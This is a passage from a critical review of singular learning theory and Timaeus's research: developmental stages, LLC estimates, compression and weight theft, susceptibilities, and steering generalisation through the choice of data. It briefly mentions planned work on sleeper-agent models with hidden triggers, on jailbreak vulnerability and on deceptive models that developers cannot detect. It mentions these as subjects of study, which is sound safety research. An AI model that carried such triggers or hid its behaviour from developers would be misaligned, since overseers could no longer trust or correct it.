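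The results also show why "phase transition" was an awkward name. LM4 lasts 8,500 steps, as long as the three earlier stages together. The heads that later make up the induction circuit begin to work together in LM2, before any visible change in what they attend to. Induction heads, the programme's standard example of a sudden change, therefore form over three stages. Hoogland and colleagues expected changes in larger models to be more gradual still, with only brief pauses between them.

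Once Timaeus called these periods "developmental stages", it no longer had to show that a shift in the posterior caused each one. The change was honest, but it gave up much of what the original conjecture predicted. A stage is now defined as the period between two points where the LLC curve levels off, so finding stages doesn't confirm the theory. Researchers can still test whether those points line up with changes identified independently.

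The stages in which the LLC falls are a more direct problem. In the regression model, the LLC fell from step 40,000 to 320,000, while the model kept improving on typical inputs but got worse on unusually large ones. Many weights in the final normalisation layer shrank to zero, which left the output insensitive to many other parameters. The team suspected that this explained part of the fall.

The free energy formula favours simpler solutions, but a region with both lower loss and lower λ than another has lower free energy at every n. To leading order, a Bayesian learner would therefore never settle in the worse region first and move to the better one later. SGD apparently did something like that. Chen and colleagues had named a transition without a rise in λ as the main way their hypothesis could fail. One can answer that these slow declines aren't transitions, or that SGD takes a long time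 to find the simpler region. Either answer makes the posterior a poorer guide to what SGD does and when. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that no current theory of network development accounts for these stages.

### Too many transitions?

Another commenter on the launch announcement worried that a detector of phase transitions would be "firing all the time". Murfet thought it was too early to know how many transitions a large model has. He expected them to vary in size, with the big ones, such as the onset of learning from context, easiest to find. Finding small ones would take better tools, so he didn't expect researchers to be overwhelmed by them. He was more concerned that the transitions that matter for alignment might all be small, with none of intermediate size between them and the few obvious ones. Finding them might then take too much computation.

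The refined LLC is Timaeus's main tool for moving down that range. Researchers sample only the weights of one part of the network, such as an attention head, and hold the rest fixed. They can also measure the loss on one kind of data, such as code. Timaeus reported that the resulting curves showed heads taking on different roles, including induction and bracket-matching, and specialising in code or natural language.

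This helps separate changes that overlap in time, which a single curve for the whole network would blur together, and it shows where each change is happening. It doesn't reduce the number of changes, however. A large model has many heads, each with a separate curve for every kind of data, so someone still has to decide which curves to look at. The reliability of those curves also depends on the sampler, as the benchmark's head-level comparison showed.

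### A differently trained network

The cleanest recent test comes from reinforcement learning, where a network learns from rewards. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained a simulated mouse to reach cheese on an 11-by-11 grid. They first proved, under certain conditions, a version of the free energy formula for this setting that replaces loss with regret, the gap between the reward the mouse earns and the best it could earn. The formula predicts that training will move from simple policies with high regret to complex ones with low regret.

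In the main example, the cheese was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and could be anywhere on the grid in the rest. The mouse first moved up or left at random. It then headed reliably for the top-left corner, passing through the cheese on the way if it could, and finally learned to go straight to the cheese wherever it was. At each change, the regret dropped sharply and the estimated LLC rose.

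This is better evidence than the transformer stages in two respects. With only 14,520 possible states, the team could calculate the regret exactly. They also identified each phase from the mouse's behaviour, without using the LLC, so the estimates could have failed to match the phases. But Elliott and colleagues still left the exact relation between the posterior and SGD as an open problem. The awkward decline also reappeared in every run that reached the final phase, with the LLC drifting down while the mouse's behaviour hardly changed.

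The experiment extends the finding to a different kind of training, but not to larger models. Hitchcock and Hoogland say that LLC tracking has given useful interpretability results in language models of up to 100 million parameters. Timaeus has run its sampling methods on models with billions of parameters, but that doesn't show that the methods can find stages in models of that size.

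## Tests of practical use: does the programme help AI safety?

Finding developmental stages in a large model would be a scientific result, but it would make the model safer only if someone could use the stages to predict or change behaviour that matters. A critic made this point in July 2024 in the comments on an online introduction to SLT, and Murfet replied at length.

The critic, who admitted to low confidence and little familiarity with the field, could not think of an application of SLT that seemed both plausible and considerably useful. The critic thought understanding SGD better was good in general but a weak route to safety. The experiments on small transformers did not persuade the critic, because ordinary tests could have answered the same questions. For example, testing every checkpoint on repeated text would show when a model learns to continue it. The critic wanted evidence from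 cases that such tests cannot settle.

The critic also expected the behaviours that matter most to be spread across a large fraction of the weights. They might emerge without any phase transition, or through a huge number of tiny ones. In the critic's view, a tool that explained only a third of such a behaviour would not be good enough.

Murfet replied that many questions in alignment are fundamentally about generalisation. If developers train a model to low loss and discard every version that scores badly on a safety benchmark, many settings of the weights could still pass, and they may behave differently on new inputs. Bayesian learning selects among equal-loss solutions by their learning coefficients, so he thought the learning coefficient was the obvious quantity to measure. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues, including Murfet and Hoogland, later argued on similar grounds that standard testing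 can't give enough assurance about widely deployed general systems.

Murfet said the early experiments were mainly meant to validate an instrument, so the researchers had deliberately picked situations where they could verify the answers independently. This is a good defence of the experiments, but it doesn't answer the objection, because validating an instrument doesn't show that it is useful.

He did offer one less obvious success. In mid-2023 he had predicted stages in which the loss barely changes while the LLC falls, and the transformer experiments then found one such stage in the language model and two in the regression model. Some other measurement might also have detected each change, but he doubted that anyone would have known which of thousands of measurements to watch. That is a fair reply to "just check", but no theory yet explains why these stages occur.

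Both sides made concessions. The critic accepted that SLT makes some non-trivial correct predictions, and that fundamental science is reasonable to work on, especially if AI speeds it up. Murfet accepted the worries about phase transitions and wrote that "the proof is in the pudding and the pudding has yet to arrive". The introduction's author agreed that SLT had not yet revealed anything deep and concrete about a real model that other methods couldn't.

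Murfet then asked what would change the critic's mind, and whether it would help if SLT made non-trivial, verified predictions about fine-tuning (the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions and please human raters). The critic answered that a notable improvement in predicting how models behave, even in a subset of cases, would change their view a lot.

### Why Hoogland expects theory to matter

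Hoogland originally based his case for the programme on dangerous capabilities that appear unexpectedly. In a forum reply, collected in *All of Jesse Hoogland's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that he didn't expect every dangerous capability to appear in a phase transition, but that those that do are more dangerous because nobody can anticipate them, so they seemed the most important place to start.

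John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, thought that Hoogland and colleagues had undersold their July 2023 plan, and made a stronger argument for it in the comments. He argued that a model changes slowly between transitions, so observers can see where its behaviour is heading and have plenty of warning. Extrapolation fails at a transition, so transitions are what safety researchers most need to detect, even if most learning is gradual.

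Wentworth's argument is a good reason to watch for sudden changes by any method. SLT adds something only if the LLC gives earlier warning than ordinary tests or catches changes they miss. Mikhail Samin asked in the same comments whether researchers could see a transition coming. Murfet answered that performance lags behind the underlying change and that the learning coefficient had seemed to move earlier in the polygon model, but he didn't know whether this was early enough to catch a structure as it starts to form. Timaeus also weakened the argument somewhat by finding that the stages it identifies need not be fast. A change that takes thousands of steps leaves time to extrapolate if someone is tracking the right quantity.

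Vanessa Kosoy called the agenda one of the most interesting in alignment, but thought it should centre on understanding generalisation rather than transitions. Hoogland's case has since moved in that direction. In *SLT for AI Safety* (July 2025), he argued that developers align models with essentially the same methods they use to make them more capable, and that the main difference is the training data. Training a model to predict web text gives it general abilities, while safety fine-tuning applies the same procedure to examples of helpful and harmless answers. If researchers understood how data shape a network's internal structure, they could choose data that produce the structure they want. Hoogland conceded that this would not guarantee safety on its own, and that it would put a greater burden on other areas of safety work.

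In his September 2025 talk, *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, Hoogland compared today's AI developers to the engineers who improved steam engines by tinkering. After a boiler explosion in Norwich killed ten people in 1817, a parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests. Thermodynamics came decades later and explained what the engineers had been doing. The comparison supports theory in the long run, but the committee's measures didn't depend on thermodynamics. Hoogland likened safety valves to guardrails and pressure tests to evaluations of dangerous capabilities. He claims that such measures will stop being enough as AI systems grow more powerful, but the history of steam engines can't show whether he is right.

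### What Timaeus promised and what it published

In February 2024, Timaeus said it was impatient to connect its ideas with central problems in alignment. It aimed to analyse GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, by the end of the year, and said it needed more computing power to study larger models. A year later, Timaeus had applied its sampling methods to models larger than GPT-2, but the research results in its review did not include the GPT-2 analysis it had planned.

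Murfet had also told the critic about planned projects on safety fine-tuning and on "sleeper agents", models that behave well until a particular trigger appears. These projects would have come close to the kind of test the critic wanted. But Timaeus later said that its proposal on the funding site Manifund, apparently the one Murfet had in mind, had not raised the full amount, so the organisation had skipped to the last project on the list, which concerned evaluations.

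That project, "singular psychometrics", was a partnership with the UK AI Security Institute. Its aim was to find out whether the LLC can distinguish a model that has memorised a benchmark from one that has learned the skill. This matters for safety because a model's score on a memorised benchmark is a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere. Timaeus expected to finish by the end of March 2025 and share a final update in April, but no such update seems to be public. The closest thing is a code repository, *lsoc psych*, which cites a 2025 paper by Carroll and colleagues called *Psychometrics for Pythia*, a title that fits the project. The repository contains tools for analysing LLC data and a demonstration on a model with 70 million parameters, but these don't settle whether the LLC can distinguish memorisation from learning.

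The second project with the Institute was about the theft of model weights. A thief has less data to smuggle out if the weights compress well, so knowing the theoretical limit of compression would help defenders. Timaeus planned to finish this project by April 2025 too. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (Urdshals, Lau and colleagues, 2025), apparently the result, came out in October and compared the LLC with how much compression a model can withstand.

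They used Pythia, a family of open language models with saved training checkpoints, in sizes up to 6.9 billion parameters. They rounded every weight to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values, and found the smallest number of values that kept the increase in loss to 0.5 or less. A model with a higher LLC should need more values, because there is less room around its solution. Their rough argument gives the number of bits needed per weight as

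b ≈ (λ/d) × log₂(1/ε)

where d is the number of weights and ε is the permitted increase in loss. Over a large part of training, the number of values needed rose along a straight line with the estimated LLC, and the line fitted very well (R² = 0.98).

This is useful evidence about the estimator, because here the estimate for a large language model tracks something researchers can measure independently. It is weaker evidence for the formula. With ε = 0.5, log₂(1/ε) is 1, and λ is never more than d/2, so the formula gives at most half a bit per weight. Any rounding scheme with two or more values needs at least one bit per weight, so terms that the formula leaves out must account for much of the actual number of bits.

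Part of the fit also has a simpler explanation. The LLC and the number of values needed both rise during training, and two quantities that rise together will often lie near a straight line when plotted against each other. The main results don't show whether the LLC predicts compressibility better than, say, the number of training steps does. Urdshals and colleagues also left some checkpoints out of the fits.

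The main text doesn't apply the result to theft. As the critic objected in 2024, the easiest way to find out how far a known method can compress a particular model is to run the method. A good estimate of the LLC could be more useful for bounding how far methods not yet invented could compress a model, but its correlation with the results of current methods is only weak evidence for that.

Timaeus's boldest promise, made in February 2025, was to demonstrate concrete safety improvements for current frontier models within 6 to 12 months. In the same update, it described projects on predicting how vulnerable models are to jailbreaks, malicious fine-tuning and hidden triggers. No publication seems to have reported such an improvement by February 2026. Two of the group's papers from January 2026 concerned a simulated mouse and language models with 3 million parameters. Timaeus did deliver the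 method it had promised for around April 2025, which measures how a model's parts respond to its data.

### Susceptibilities and data attribution

Timaeus calls these measurements susceptibilities, after the physics term for how strongly a material responds to an outside field. Here the outside influence is a slight change in the training data, such as making a particular token in a particular context count a little more. The susceptibility measures how much this change affects the freedom of part of the model, such as one attention head, to vary without raising the loss.

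They can estimate it without retraining the model. They sample weights near the trained ones, as they do for the LLC, and record how the loss on that token and the overall loss vary together as the head's weights change. This gives a table with one number for each pair of head and token. They can then break the table into a few main patterns, each linking a group of heads to a kind of text.

In the 3-million-parameter language model, the second pattern linked the induction heads to repeated text. The method recovered a known circuit without having it specified in advance, which is encouraging, but researchers had already found induction heads by other means. Wang and Murfet (2026) also report in *Patterning* that half of the clusters that susceptibilities picked out in a 14-million-parameter Pythia model matched features that sparse autoencoders, a rival interpretability tool, had found in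 a 70-million-parameter one. The matches suggest that the method finds something real, but the unmatched clusters could be new discoveries or noise. Neither this comparison nor the induction-head result concerns a behaviour that matters for safety.

A closely related method does data attribution, which identifies the training examples responsible for a model's behaviour. It estimates how giving one example more weight would change the model's performance on another. On a set of photographs, its groupings of aquatic mammals, snakes and birds matched the known categories. In his September 2025 talk, Hoogland said that forthcoming papers would show what he and his colleagues thought was state-of-the-art performance at predicting the effect of retraining a model on altered data. He was claiming to beat existing methods, which the rest of the programme rarely does, but he gave no figures in the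 talk. Attribution could help safety researchers trace a harmful behaviour to the training examples behind it, though his examples were about animals and developmental stages.

### Choosing data to shape a network

Wang and Murfet took the next step and ran the measurement backwards. If χ is the table of susceptibilities, a small change dh in the weighting of the data changes the chosen internal measurements by

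dμ = χ dh

They solve this equation for the smallest change in the data that would produce a desired internal change. They call this method patterning and have tested it twice.

In the first test, they tried to control induction heads in the 3-million-parameter language model. They picked the tokens that the second pattern tied most strongly to the induction circuit, multiplied their weight in training by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost never formed. With a weight of four, they formed earlier, and the models often had three, compared with one or sometimes two in normal training.

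The intervention worked, but it's hard to say how much the theory contributed. Induction heads continue repeated text, and the selected tokens were largely ones that complete a repetition. A much simpler rule might have done just as well by giving more or less weight to any token that completes a repeat of an earlier pair. Wang and Murfet compared their models with normally trained ones, but not with models trained using such a rule. Removing the tokens also had the side effect of changing how the model responded to numbers and parts of words.

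The second test is more interesting for safety. They trained small transformers to decide whether a string of brackets is correctly nested, as (()) is and ))(( isn't. The training data left out every string that has equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but bad nesting, so a model could get a perfect score either by checking the nesting or by just counting each kind of bracket. Only its answers on the missing strings would show which rule it had learned. This is a small version of Murfet's problem from 2024, in which two models pass the same tests and then behave differently.

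Since both rules fit the training data perfectly, a Bayesian learner should prefer whichever has the lower LLC. Wang and Murfet measured how each training string affected the LLC of each solution. If giving a string more weight raises the LLC of counting more than that of nesting, adding similar strings should push training towards nesting. They generated two kinds of extra string in this way and trained 100 models on each dataset. A model scores close to 1 on the missing strings if it checks nesting and close to 0 if it counts.

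| Training data | Intended effect | Mean score on the missing strings |
|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.310 |
| With "almost nested" strings | More counting | 0.004 |
| With "almost equal" strings | More nesting | 0.497 |

Both interventions moved the models in the intended direction, and the extra strings did not show which rule to learn, because both rules classify them identically. This is the programme's best result on practical use. It comes close to the critic's standard, since measurements inspired by SLT helped predict how a change in the data would alter behaviour outside the training distribution.

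Only one of the two sets of strings changed the LLCs as predicted. The "almost nested" strings raised the LLC of nesting and left that of counting nearly unchanged. The "almost equal" strings were supposed to raise the LLC of counting, but they lowered the LLC of both solutions, and nesting's fell more. Wang and Murfet suggest that the changes may have been too large for an equation that assumes tiny ones. In both cases, though, SGD moved towards the solution whose LLC had fallen relative to the other's, which is some evidence for the disputed link between the posterior and ordinary training.

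Steering also worked much better towards counting, the cruder rule, than towards nesting. Every model trained with the "almost nested" strings learned to count, but steering towards nesting raised the average score only to about one half. A developer who needs a model to learn the intended rule would want a far more reliable method.

A bigger problem for safety is that Wang and Murfet knew which solution each model had found before they measured anything, because their 30 models' scores on the missing strings ran from near zero to near one. With a deceptive model, developers might have no labelled examples of the good and bad solutions, and no equivalent of the missing strings. If they did have such strings, they could add them to the training data. The experiment shows that the method can steer generalisation when researchers know the alternatives, but the critic was asking about cases where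 they can't check which solution a model has found.

Wang and Murfet list the small models, the simple tasks and the heavy computation needed to estimate susceptibilities as limitations, and write that the connection between what they control and safety properties needs further study. They discuss applications such as preventing a model from exploiting loopholes in its instructions, but the reported experiments don't test any of them.

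### Could better theory speed up capabilities?

If researchers learned to shape networks through their data, developers could use the same knowledge to build more capable ones. Samin raised this worry in 2023, when he asked whether predicting transitions would advance capabilities. Murfet answered only the part of the question about prediction.

At its launch that October, Timaeus acknowledged that progress in SLT or developmental interpretability could accelerate capabilities in the medium term. It said it was asking other alignment researchers for advice and would have "institutional forms" in place to manage the risk by the end of its current research sprint. It saw a similar danger in recruiting more scientists to the field, but argued that they would become interested in AI anyway as the risks grew more visible, so what mattered was when they started and what they worked on.

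The 2024 critic thought understanding SGD probably helps safety more than capabilities. That may be right, but Hoogland's argument about data makes it harder to be sure. If alignment and capabilities differ mainly in the choice of data, a better way of choosing data helps both. Wang and Murfet's first experiment already shows this on a small scale. They made induction heads form sooner, and those heads help a model use earlier text.
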